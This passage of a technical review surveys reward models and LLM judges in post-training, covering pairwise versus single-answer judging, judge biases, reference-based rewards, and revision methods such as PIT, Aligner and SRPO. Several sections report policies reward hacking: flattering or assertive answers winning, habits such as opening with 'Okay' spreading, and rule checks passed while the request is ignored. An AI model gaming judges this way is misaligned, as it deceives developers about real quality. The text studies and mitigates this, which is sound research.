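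Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also tested both single-answer and pairwise judges. They trained small judges to imitate the verdicts of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies against the small judges and evaluated the policies with the large model. In the pairwise version, a response's reward was the share of other responses to the same prompt that it beat. With both kinds of judge, policies trained against judges that answered immediately scored well with those judges but badly with the large model, while policies trained against judges that reasoned first scored well with both the small judges and the large model, largely by gaming them.

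Pairwise judging didn't protect the policy from reward hacking here either, and training took about six times as long as with single-answer scores on the same hardware. Eight responses make 28 pairs, but comparing each response with one fixed reference takes only eight comparisons, so a fixed reference reduces the judge's workload whether or not it reduces hacking.

### What sways a pairwise judge

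*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) measured how style affects both kinds of judgment. After a judge picked the better of two MT-Bench answers, another model rewrote the losing one in a different style, with instructions not to change the facts. The judge then evaluated the pair again. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how often the rewrite reversed the verdict.

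| Change to the losing answer | Scored separately | Compared side by side |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier and more complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

In the earlier example, the bonus for flattery seems to grow when the judge reads both answers. Larger judges were no better at resisting the three changes. On average across those changes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama reversed 37.8% of its pairwise verdicts, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama reversed 32.8%.

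Some of the reversals could be reasonable, since MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a more confident answer may really be better. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with formatting instructions that a program can check. When two answers followed all the instructions equally well, separate scoring rated them equal 85% to 93% of the time. The pairwise judges could declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases. In a further test, one answer broke some of the instructions. Making that answer more assertive sharply reduced the pairwise judges' accuracy, especially when it broke only one or two of the three instructions, but barely affected separate scoring.

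The advantage of separate scoring may be smaller in training than in these tests. A scale from 1 to 7 can hide a small bias, because two answers can get the same whole number even if the judge slightly favours one. Developers often train instead on an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, which preserves small preferences. Group-relative training acts on any remaining difference between scores, and GRPO enlarges small differences by dividing by the standard deviation.

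Pairwise judges also favour one position over another. The usual fix is to run the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time. Tripathi and colleagues combined the two results, while Zhang and colleagues tested their judge by counting a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders. Under that rule, a judge that guesses at random passes 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first answer never passes. Their 8-billion-parameter judge passed 83% of the time on familiar data but only 54% on answers from a different model. A policy's answers become less familiar to the judge as the policy trains, so the lower figure may better predict the judge's accuracy during training.

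A position bias matters less when every new answer is compared with the same reference in the same position, since it helps or hurts them all by roughly the same amount. A bias towards length or confidence is more dangerous because the policy controls both.

Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Tripathi and colleagues found such inconsistencies in 10.8% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Using a single fixed reference hides the problem. The policy might replace an answer that loses to the reference with one that beats it, even though the judge would prefer the old answer in a direct comparison.

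A judge may also pick the right answer for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared the explanations of pairwise judges with critiques written by people. Among the strong commercial models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict with a flawed explanation 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, because it's hard to reach a correct number by accident, whereas a guess between two answers is right half the time. These figures depend on another model's assessment of the explanations, and a judge could have a valid reason that the human critic didn't mention. Still, a judge that prefers the right answer because it looks well organised will reward a policy for producing answers with that appearance.

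To fix this, they trained the judge with a reward for making the same main points as the human critic, as well as for picking the right answer. This made two judges more accurate on held-out comparisons than training on verdicts alone. Because human critiques are expensive, they also trained a model to predict the extra reward for comparisons without one.

An older experiment shows that earlier drafts can mislead a judge too. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which could see the earlier drafts, scored each version and suggested changes. Three hired readers graded each version without seeing the other versions. The second copy's scores rose well above the readers' grades and stayed high, while the readers' grades fell at the end. A third copy, which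 read one essay at a time, gave scores that stayed close to the readers' grades.

The judge in the conversation could see at least one earlier round, so this looks like evidence against showing a judge the previous draft. But the judge also saw its own advice and scores, and may have given the writer credit just for following the advice. The gap between judge and readers was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The problem was milder with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues used only 23 starting essays and models that are now obsolete, so their experiment is mainly useful as an early demonstration that a judge can keep rating each new answer above the last while readers see no improvement.

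### When every answer uses the trick

That experiment didn't change GPT-3.5's parameters. Training can spread a trick much further, and comparing a policy's answers with each other does little to stop it. Suppose the judge that adds 3 points for flattery scores a group of 16 responses of equal quality. If one response flatters, its advantage over the group average is $+2.81$, and each of the others gets $-0.19$. If 15 flatter, each gets only $+0.19$, but the one that doesn't gets $-2.81$. If all 16 flatter, the judge's error cancels and flattery earns no advantage, but a response that didn't flatter would get a negative one.

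Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed this sort of spread in a current model. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on clinical counselling and creative writing, using groups of 16 responses and a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each task. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training on creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

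The reward models' scores kept rising, but on outside benchmarks the counselling model peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing model fell from 58.9 to 54.8. These declines happened even though the reward models had learned from comparisons and the algorithm compared each response with its group.

Their remedy, Dynalize, adds information that the comparison lacks. Every five training steps, another language model reads a sample of responses, looks for suspicious habits in those that scored above their group's average, and writes a penalty for one of those habits. A judge then takes half a point off any response that shows the habit. With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing, both higher than the scores of the best checkpoint from the run without them. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" also grew in this run until a penalty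 named that habit.

A reference written before training doesn't come to include new tricks, as a group does, so a trick keeps its full value throughout training. In the flattery example, a flattering answer compared with a plain reference has the same 2-point lead over an honest one at the end of training as at the start.

### A reference as a limit

One recent method uses reference answers to restrain reward hacking without judging which answer is better. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines requests with an added rule that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer. A model can pass the check while ignoring the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro met the five-number rule with little more than the digits 0 to 4, and its quality rating fell from 9.33 out of 10 without the rule to 2.00 with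 it.

Their method, CALIF, uses a "reference-calibrated" reward that compares answers by their likelihood. Before training, the starting model writes two answers to each prompt, one to the request with the rule and one to the request alone. CALIF then measures how likely the starting model would be to write each answer if it had seen only the request, as an average per token. The first answer normally gives the lower limit and the second the upper limit. During training, a new answer that satisfies at least part of the program's check earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls between the limits. It keeps the program's reward without the bonus if its likelihood is below the lower limit, and earns nothing if it is above the upper limit.

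The lower limit is meant to catch answers that no longer respond to the request. The upper limit is meant to catch repetition, which can also raise a policy's likelihood. Yoon and colleagues removed each part in turn while training Qwen3-1.7B, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers.

| Training reward | Rules satisfied | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 |
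| Program's check alone | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Check plus a bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 |
| Check alone, with a KL penalty 50 times as strong | 23.0% | 3.98 |

When the bonus simply rose with likelihood, the answers became more than three times as long and full of repeated phrases. The full method, CALIF, kept the quality of the starting model, but it improved rule-following less than half as much as training on the check alone. Across five model configurations, average quality was 4.51 before training, 2.96 after training on the check alone and 4.59 after training with CALIF. The share of rules satisfied was 27.0% before training, 44.9% with the check alone and 34.6% with CALIF.

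CALIF is closer to a KL penalty than to a reward for beating the reference, since CALIF and the penalty both measure likelihood under the starting model. The last row of the table suggests that the two reference answers add something, because a KL penalty strong enough to preserve quality left almost no gain on the rules. But CALIF works partly by not rewarding answers that go past the upper reference, whereas a reward based on the margin of improvement would favor them. CALIF also assumes that the starting model already answers the request well, so likelihood under that model is a poor measure of success when the purpose of training is to write something better than the model can.

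### Where comparison has helped

Comparison helps most clearly when the judge is too weak to score a single answer reliably. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) tested judges of several sizes on pairs of reasoning traces, one written with a hint and one without, using Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings as the standard. Small judges did little better than chance when they rated traces one at a time, but were much steadier when they compared them. The paper attributes the poor results of training on single-answer scores to these near-random ratings. It used different statistics for the two kinds of judging, so the size of the advantage is hard to estimate. Comparing pairs did not help Kenton and colleagues' weaker judge, but that judge was checking final answers in mathematics, where two solutions can easily both be right or both be wrong.

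Comparison has also worked well in creative writing, where there is no correct answer to check. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a policy with a pairwise judge that writes its own principles and a critique before deciding. The policy improved steadily and resisted hacking far better than one trained on a single-answer score. As in Echo-N1, though, the more successful judge reasoned in words while the other only gave a number, so the improvement may have come more from the written critique than from the comparison.

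Evidence on how to train reward models is also inconclusive. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) collects earlier experiments that trained them on either pairs or single scores. Training on pairs gave better results in mathematical reasoning and in ranking speech quality, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

In the successful cases, the judge could rank two answers more reliably than it could score one, and the reward usually had a ceiling. Only Echo-N1 tested adding a fixed reference while keeping the same reward model, but it also added a ceiling, and the two changes together delayed hacking by about 1,000 samples. Comparison failed where the two answers often had no real difference in quality, or where the judge favoured style over substance. It also can't help if the policy controls the reference and learns to write a weak one. Even in the favourable cases, a developer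 needs some check from outside the comparison, such as a benchmark or human readers, to know when winning more comparisons no longer means the answers are better.

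## How is a model trained to read an answer and write a better one?

*Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced PIT (ImPlicit self-ImprovemenT), the fullest example of training a policy with the reference answer in its input.

The training method was designed as an alternative to Self-Refine, which prompts a model to criticise its own answer and then rewrite it. Self-Refine depends on a good description of what "better" means, and a model simply asked to be more helpful mostly wrote longer answers. But anyone who trains a reward model already has thousands of pairs of answers, labelled to show which is better. Each pair is an example of an improvement, so a model can learn what people want from the pairs, without a written description.

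PIT uses two models of the same size. A policy trained on preferences in the usual way writes the first answer. The PIT model then reads the prompt and that answer and writes a replacement. Another method, SRPO, trains a single model for both jobs. The PIT model is trained in three stages, each using a different third of the preference data.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The input is the prompt and the worse answer of a pair, and the target is the better one. In the earlier ocean example, the model would read the request for two species and the answer that lists three, and learn to write "Dolphin and shark". Wang, Hou and colleagues also tried training the model to avoid bad revisions, such as turning the better answer into the worse one, but this lowered its performance.

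### A reward model that reads both answers

The second stage trains a gap reward model, which takes a prompt, a new answer and a reference, and returns a number $g(\text{new}, \text{reference})$ for how much better the new answer is. Write $w$ for the better answer in a pair and $l$ for the worse one. The pair gives four possible inputs, and their gaps should come out in this order:

$$g(w,l) \;>\; g(w,w) \approx g(l,l) \;>\; g(l,w).$$

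The loss is the sum of five terms, one for each pair of these gaps that should differ. Each term is $-\log\sigma$ of the gap that should be larger minus the gap that should be smaller.

An earlier version without the two identical pairs failed. It compared only $g(w,l)$ with $g(l,w)$, and the model learned to ignore the reference. If $g$ is just a score $s$ for the new answer, the comparison becomes $s(w)$ against $s(l)$, which is how an ordinary reward model learns. The loss therefore doesn't require the model to use the reference.

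With the identical pairs, two of the five comparisons keep the new answer the same and change only the reference. One compares $g(w,l)$ with $g(w,w)$, and the other compares $g(l,l)$ with $g(l,w)$. A model that ignores the reference gives the two gaps in each comparison the same value, so training can lower its loss on each comparison below $\log 2$, about 0.69, only if it learns to use the reference.

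However, a plain difference of scores, $s(\text{new}) - s(\text{reference})$, puts all four gaps in the right order. The loss therefore makes the model read the reference but doesn't make it learn anything beyond subtraction. Since subtracting the reference's score leaves the best policy unchanged, even the shortcut would have given reinforcement learning the same goal as a perfect difference of scores. The identical pairs can change that goal only if the model also learns something about how the two answers relate.

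Wang, Hou and colleagues had other reasons to train a gap model. Earlier work had found that ordinary reward models rank answers unreliably when both score highly, and that modelling the gap directly is less noisy than subtracting two scores. Their own test, on 128 pairs per dataset, gives mixed support. On Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, the gap model and an ordinary reward model each picked the better answer 65.6% of the time. On Reddit summaries, the gap model was right slightly more often (72.7% against 68.8%, a difference of five pairs). On synthetic instructions with several requirements each, it was right 96.1% of the time and the ordinary model 87.5%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. This may be because a missing requirement is easier to notice next to an answer that meets it.

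The sign of a single gap is arbitrary, because the loss only compares gaps for the same prompt and doesn't change if a constant is added to all of them. The trained gap model gives a negative number when the two answers are identical, which they interpreted as a penalty for repeating the reference, but the sign alone doesn't show this.

### Two rounds of reinforcement learning

In the third stage, the PIT model writes a revision $y$ of a reference, and the gap model scores it. The objective is

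$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(y, y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{\text{ref}}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where the starting model is the PIT model after fine-tuning. In the first round, the references are the better and worse answers in the dataset. In the second round, they come from the ordinary policy, whose answers PIT will have to improve in use. That policy doesn't change during the second round, so PIT can't raise its reward by making the drafts worse.

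The order matters because the policy's answers are harder to improve. On Anthropic's conversations, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers 72% of the time and the dataset's better answers 17% of the time. Fine-tuning had only taught the PIT model to write answers like those in the dataset, so at first its attempt to improve one of the policy's answers would often make it worse.

### What does seeing the reference buy?

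Suppose the gap is exactly the difference of two scores, $r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$. In the usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the reference's score then contributes the same factor to every possible revision and cancels:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, y_{\text{ref}}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x, y_{\text{ref}})\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The reference now appears only in the first factor. Under this assumption, a visible reference helps only if it makes the fine-tuned model more likely to write good answers.

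If an excellent answer scores 3, an ordinary one scores 1, and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the excellent answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The table shows the result for three starting points.

| What the model reads | Excellent answers before training | Excellent answers under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 10% | 45% |
| Prompt and a useful draft | 40% | 83% |
| Prompt and a misleading draft | 5% | 28% |

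With a weak penalty such as $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would write the excellent answer almost every time in all three cases. Real training doesn't reach this policy because it can only reinforce answers that the model samples. A draft that raises the chance of a good answer from one in 100,000 to one in ten can therefore determine whether the model learns anything.

A draft can raise that chance by supplying content. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, built an artificial task in which the answer is the sum of two values, each found only in a different wrong solution. A 4-billion-parameter model got it right 76.7% of the time when it read the solutions, and never when it saw only the problem or only the solutions' final answers. *KARL* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, gives a more natural example. An agent was asked which companies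 cared about a certain topic and why. It combined several attempts into an answer that was better than any one of them and included a point that only 40% of them had found.

A draft can also shorten the search. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. Given a draft whose only mistake is in the last step, it only has to find and redo that step. Even if it finds the mistake just half the time, it succeeds 45% of the time. But if the mistake is in the first step, there may be nothing worth keeping. In one of its prompts, *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) tries to get the benefit without the risk by telling the model to treat the draft as unverified but not to start from scratch.

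Evidence that revising an answer works better than starting again is hard to interpret, because revising often uses more computation. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) had a model write eight solutions to each problem and revise each one four times, then took a majority vote. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, up from 29.4% with a majority vote on unrevised solutions. A stronger model improved only from 79.0% to 81.6%. But each revision took three calls to the model, so the method used 104 calls per problem, compared with eight for the vote without revision.

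The formula above also assumes that every answer has a single score. Such scores can't describe the circular preferences that Tripathi and colleagues found in some judges, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With these preferences, the best revision depends on the reference. A policy that sees the reference can replace C with B and B with A, which a policy that sees only the prompt can't do. This may not be a benefit, because a policy that repeatedly revised its own answers under these preferences would go from C to B to A and back to C, winning every comparison but ending with the answer it started from.

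### How well did PIT work?

Wang, Hou and colleagues ran their experiments on PaLM 2 Bison, a Google model from 2023, so the gains may differ in size on current models. They used GPT-4 to judge 128 examples and DeBERTa, a small reward model trained by the Open Assistant project, to judge 1,000. The table gives net win rates (wins minus losses) in percentage points.

| Data | Comparison | GPT-4 | DeBERTa | People |
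|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | PIT against the original answers | +28.1 | +14.0 | |
| Conversations | Self-Refine against the original answers | +43.8 | +8.9 | |
| Conversations | PIT against Self-Refine | −3.9 | +3.7 | +23.5 |
| Summaries | PIT against the original answers | +20.3 | +7.2 | |
| Synthetic instructions | PIT against the original answers | +33.6 | | |
| Synthetic instructions | PIT against Self-Refine | +10.2 | | |

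PIT improved the original answers on all three datasets. It is less clear whether PIT beat Self-Refine. The two automatic judges gave conflicting results on conversations, but the standard error is about 8 points for GPT-4 and 3 for DeBERTa, so both results are consistent with a tie. The lead on synthetic instructions could also be due to chance.

The human result is much stronger. Five people judged 170 pairs, with two people judging each pair and any disagreement counted as a tie. PIT won 80 pairs, lost 40 and tied 50, a lead of nearly four standard errors. Wang, Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's tendency to rate long, detailed answers highly. Self-Refine tends to produce such answers, even when the details have little to do with the question. They also point out that DeBERTa was trained on the same preference data as PIT, so it may be biased towards PIT's answers.

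Both rounds of reinforcement learning seem to be necessary. Measured with DeBERTa, the net win rate over the original answers was 4.4 points with only the first round and 0.2 with only the second. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. With only the second round, the reward stopped rising at about the level for answers no better than the reference.

Starting on the harder references probably caused trouble because neither model had experience with answers that good. The fine-tuned model had only learned to write answers like the dataset's, and the gap model had never judged better ones. If the gap behaved like a simple difference of scores, harder references wouldn't make a good revision harder to recognise. The first round may have worked mainly as ordinary reinforcement learning, which brought the PIT model closer to the policy's level.

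Retries on agent tasks show a similar slow start. In *R$^3$L* (2026), a model reflects on an attempt and then tries again. In most setups, the retries earned about the same reward as the first attempts during an early warm-up period and more from then on. Over all of training, a 7-billion-parameter model's retries beat its first attempts 73.9% of the time on simulated household tasks and 36.5% on simulated shopping.

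Repeating the revision gave PIT no steady gain. Wang, Hou and colleagues had PIT revise its answers five times in a row and ranked the versions with Elo, a rating system from chess. On conversations, the original answers scored 921 and the successive revisions scored 1033, 1016, 1018, 1036 and 1025. On summaries, the second revision ranked highest and the fourth ranked lowest. The researchers suggest that the datasets were too easy to need more revisions. Another possible reason is that training never included PIT's own revisions as references, though the researchers describe a third round that would add them.

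In one of their examples, PIT was asked how many terms a mayor can serve and wrote, falsely, that Chicago limits its mayor to three. All five revisions contain the claim, and several are identical. A developer could stop revising once the answer stops changing, but an unchanged answer isn't necessarily right.

They also tried having the model write a critique before its revision, using the synthetic data and supervised training only. This made the revisions worse, perhaps because the critiques in the data were poor.

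PIT's output comes from a second model with extra training and a second chance to answer, and both could help even if the model couldn't see the draft. The experiments don't compare PIT with a simpler method, in which the policy writes two answers and an ordinary reward model picks the one it scores higher. The second answer would replace the first half the time. If the reward model agrees with the evaluator on 65% of pairs, the net win rate over the first answers would be 15 points, about the same as PIT's 14.0 from DeBERTa. A fairer test of whether seeing the draft helps would be to train a copy of PIT with the draft hidden.

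### Aligner, a corrector for other models

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model, with 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters, to turn a question and an original answer into a corrected answer, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The training data started as answers from several open models to about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles, leaving unchanged any that already met them.

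PIT's fine-tuning always trains the model to produce a different answer, but a model that corrects a strong model's answers must sometimes change very little. Ji and colleagues therefore first trained Aligner on part of the data to copy the answer it was given, then trained it on corrections. This warm-up improved the final results. The finished model adjusts how much it rewrites to the quality of the original answer.

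They justify training the corrector by itself with an inequality. Write $\mu$ for the corrector, $\pi$ for the model it corrects, $y_o$ for the original answer and $y_c$ for the correction. The combined system can reach $y_c$ through many different drafts, so its probability of writing $y_c$ is at least the probability of going through $y_o$:

$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \;\le\; -\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x) - \log \pi(y_o \mid x).$$

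The last term doesn't depend on the corrector, so training $\mu$ lowers an upper limit on the whole system's loss. However, the limit is very loose for long answers, so the experiments are better evidence. If each token in a 100-token draft has a probability of 0.5, the last term alone is 69.

Aligner needs only the text of an answer, so one trained corrector works with models whose parameters are private. Ji and colleagues tested it on answers from 11 models, from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. They report that the 7-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by an average of 68.9% on tests of empathy and of reasoning about dialogues. On two safety datasets, helpfulness improved by 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. On one of those datasets, Aligner made the answers of three of the 11 models less helpful, including those of Llama2-70B-Chat.

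A corrector can be much smaller than the model it corrects. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, adding the 2-billion-parameter Aligner to GPT-4 Turbo raised its length-controlled win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. Such a small model probably could not have written answers that good from the prompt alone, so this is some of the best evidence that improving an answer can be easier than writing one. But prompting GPT-4 to criticise itself improved its helpfulness more than the 7-billion-parameter Aligner did (26.6% against 17.5%), while Aligner improved harmlessness more (26.9% against 15.3%).

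This approach requires running an extra model for every answer. A developer can avoid this by training the original model on new preference pairs, each made of an original answer and its correction. Ji and colleagues did this for three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, which became safer and more helpful. Three rounds of the usual procedure improved only helpfulness.

Aligner is one of many methods that learn from pairs of bad and good answers. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) describes several in which a stronger model or an answer key supplies the good ones. In those cases, part of the gain may come from ordinary imitation of a better model.

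### Combining several answers

Much of the work since 2025 puts several attempts at a mathematics problem in the model's input as references and rewards the model for a correct final answer. The reward does not depend on how that answer compares with the references.

In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to read eight solutions and write a final one, and called the resulting model AggLM. They also trained the same starting model on the same problems without the solutions, a comparison missing from PIT. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of competition problems.

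| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the problem alone | 33.0% | 34.5% |
| Reads eight solutions first | 41.5% | 46.5% |

A majority vote over the eight solutions scores 42.4%. The untrained model scored slightly lower than that, and the trained model scored 4 points higher. Training on the same problems barely improved the model that answered from scratch, probably because Qwen3-1.7B had already had a lot of training of that kind. Combining solutions was newer to it, so it had more room to improve. A single model trained on both tasks did nearly as well on each as the models trained on one. On one of the contests, the trained AggLM also wrote fewer tokens per problem than the original solver, about 3,000 compared with about 10,000.

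As with PIT's two rounds, the difficulty of the references greatly affected the results. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues call a set of solutions hard if its most common answer is wrong. Training only on hard sets gave an average of 41.7%, almost the same as no training, because the model rarely earned a reward. Training on all the data, most of it easy, gave 43.0%. Training on all the hard sets plus half as many easy ones gave 46.5%.

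*Learning to Refine* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) used supervised training instead. A larger teacher model read four of the student's own solutions and wrote a better one for the student to imitate. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 39.4% whether it combined its solutions or voted among them. Afterwards it scored 73.6% by combining and 70.5% by voting. Voting improved almost as much as combining, so most of the gain came from better first solutions. This is because half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems directly.

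Their smaller ablation shows why both kinds of example help. The figures are for one contest, with 20,000 training examples in each case.

| Training examples | One solution | After combining four |
|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Combining only | 26.4% | 45.0% |
| Half of each | 37.5% | 51.5% |

A model trained only to combine gained far more from reading its solutions, but had worse solutions to read.

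The solutions a model reads in training often come from an older or different model. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) mixes ordinary prompts with prompts that contain solutions from the frozen starting model. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) identify this mismatch as a weakness, the same one that PIT's second round addresses. Their method, ParaGator, trains on the model's current solutions. It rewards a batch of solutions if at least one is right, which encourages variety, and rewards the combined answer if it is right. The mismatch isn't always serious, though. AggLM learned only from a 1.7-billion-parameter model's solutions, but it still beat a majority vote by 3.6 points on average when it read an 8-billion-parameter model's solutions.

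*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewards the first solutions only for the quality of the final answer, so a wrong solution can earn credit if it helps the model reach the right answer. To train the combining step, it compares each final answer only with others written from the same set of solutions. Otherwise, an answer would look good merely because its set contained several correct solutions. The paper reports much lower variance with this baseline, which has the same purpose as subtracting a reference's score.

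SPIRAL and GRPO started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used the same amount of computing for training. The two trained models scored about the same when they wrote one solution, and also when the answer was chosen by majority vote among several solutions. When each model repeatedly combined its own solutions, the one trained with SPIRAL scored up to 13.5% higher.

*R2-Write* (2026) trains a model to reflect on and revise its writing in its reasoning, before it answers. One reward comes from a judge that compares the final text with a high-quality reference the model never sees. A second reward depends on whether the model made the changes it had planned.

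### Reading answers or starting afresh

A model sometimes reads only wrong solutions and still gets the right answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that their trained model did this 5.9% of the time, and Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues print an example. The model may have combined the correct parts of the wrong solutions, or it may have solved the problem again by itself. To test this, Farmanfarmaian gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had no special training in combining answers, the same problems with and without solutions to read.

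| Correct solutions among the four | Model reads them | Model starts afresh | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

Reading four wrong solutions made the model less accurate than reading none. Reading helped a lot when two or more were correct, but a vote did at least as well without generating another solution. Reading should be most useful in the middle row, where a vote usually fails, but its advantage over starting afresh wasn't statistically significant there. The experiment used 60 problems, only about 20 of which contributed to the test in the top row.

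Farmanfarmaian couldn't establish why reading wrong solutions makes the model less accurate. The model often repeated one of the wrong answers it had read, but solutions to other problems also lowered its accuracy, by 16 points. The model may do worse partly because it writes less. It wrote about 1,700 tokens when given four wrong solutions, compared with 8,300 when it started from scratch.

Training might fix this, since rewarding a model for correct answers could teach it when to set the solutions aside. Hamid and colleagues list this among the things SPIRAL should learn. Testing whether a model learns this would require running Farmanfarmaian's comparison on a trained model and splitting the results by how many of the solutions were right.

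## Can one model learn both to answer and to improve answers?

Unlike PIT, Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO) trains a single model both to answer a prompt and to improve an answer. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, set this up as a game between two policies. The improver $\pi_\dagger(y' \mid y, x)$ reads an answer $y$ and earns the probability that people would prefer its revision $y'$. The answerer $\pi(y \mid x)$ sees only the prompt, and does well when its answers leave the improver little to gain:

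$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi_\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_\dagger}\big[P(y' \succ y \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

The two KL penalties have opposite signs because the improver maximises this quantity and the answerer minimises it.

### From a game to a supervised loss

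Games like this are usually hard to train, because each player's best move depends on the other's. Here the improver's best move doesn't. Once it has an answer in front of it, it faces an ordinary KL-penalised problem with win probability as the reward, whatever policy wrote the answer. The solution has the usual form:

$$\pi_\dagger^*(y' \mid y, x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y' \mid y, x)\, e^{P(y' \succ y \mid x)/\beta}}{Z(y,x)}.$$

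Here the normalising term $Z(y,x)$ also measures how easy $y$ is to beat, since it is large when the starting model often writes something people prefer to $y$. Putting this improver back into the game leaves the answerer with a cost of $\beta \log Z(y,x)$ for each answer, so its best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}{Z(y,x)}.$$

As before, $Z$ is too hard to compute for real text. Choi and colleagues get rid of it by algebra. Write $a(y' \mid y)$ for the logarithm of how many times likelier the improver is than the starting model to turn $y$ into $y'$, and $A(y)$ for the same quantity when the answerer writes $y$ from the prompt alone. The two formulas above then give

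$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \beta\, a(y' \mid y) - \beta A(y) + \text{constant}.$$

Swapping $y$ and $y'$ gives a second equation with the same constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant, and for a labelled pair with winner $w$ and loser $l$ it leads to the loss

$$\Big(\beta\big[a(w \mid l) - a(l \mid w) + A(w) - A(l)\big] - 1\Big)^2.$$

(The two $A$ terms are swapped in the paper's general equation but correct in its loss for labelled pairs.) Training on this loss makes the model more likely to write the winner, both from scratch and when given the loser. The method needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, with no reward model and no sampling during training. Unlike the derivation of DPO, it doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

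A second loss trains the improver alone. It uses the fact that an answer compared with itself wins half the time, much as PIT's gap reward model learns from identical pairs. The model should favour the winning answer over the losing one whichever it is shown, even when that means repeating the answer it was given.

SRPO minimises a weighted average of the two losses. Choi and colleagues state that any weighting leads to the solution of the game, but this is false when all the weight is on one loss. The improver's loss alone can't train the answerer because it doesn't contain it. The joint loss contains both but doesn't determine each one separately. In a small example with three answers, an answerer identical to the starting model can fit the joint loss perfectly, as long as the improver compensates.

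### An example with three answers

Choi and colleagues use that example to show why the game might be useful. Answer $y_2$ beats both $y_0$ and $y_1$, and $y_0$ beats $y_1$ almost every time. They drew 10,000 pairs in two ways, once with all three answers equally common and once with $y_1$ making up 70% of the draws and the others 15% each.

| Answer | Beats $y_0$ | Beats $y_1$ | Beats $y_2$ | Average, even data | Average, skewed data | SRPO's answerer |
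|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ | 50% | 99% | 30% | 0.597 | 0.813 | 0.355 |
| $y_1$ | 1% | 50% | 25% | 0.253 | 0.389 | 0.257 |
| $y_2$ | 70% | 75% | 50% | 0.650 | 0.705 | 0.388 |

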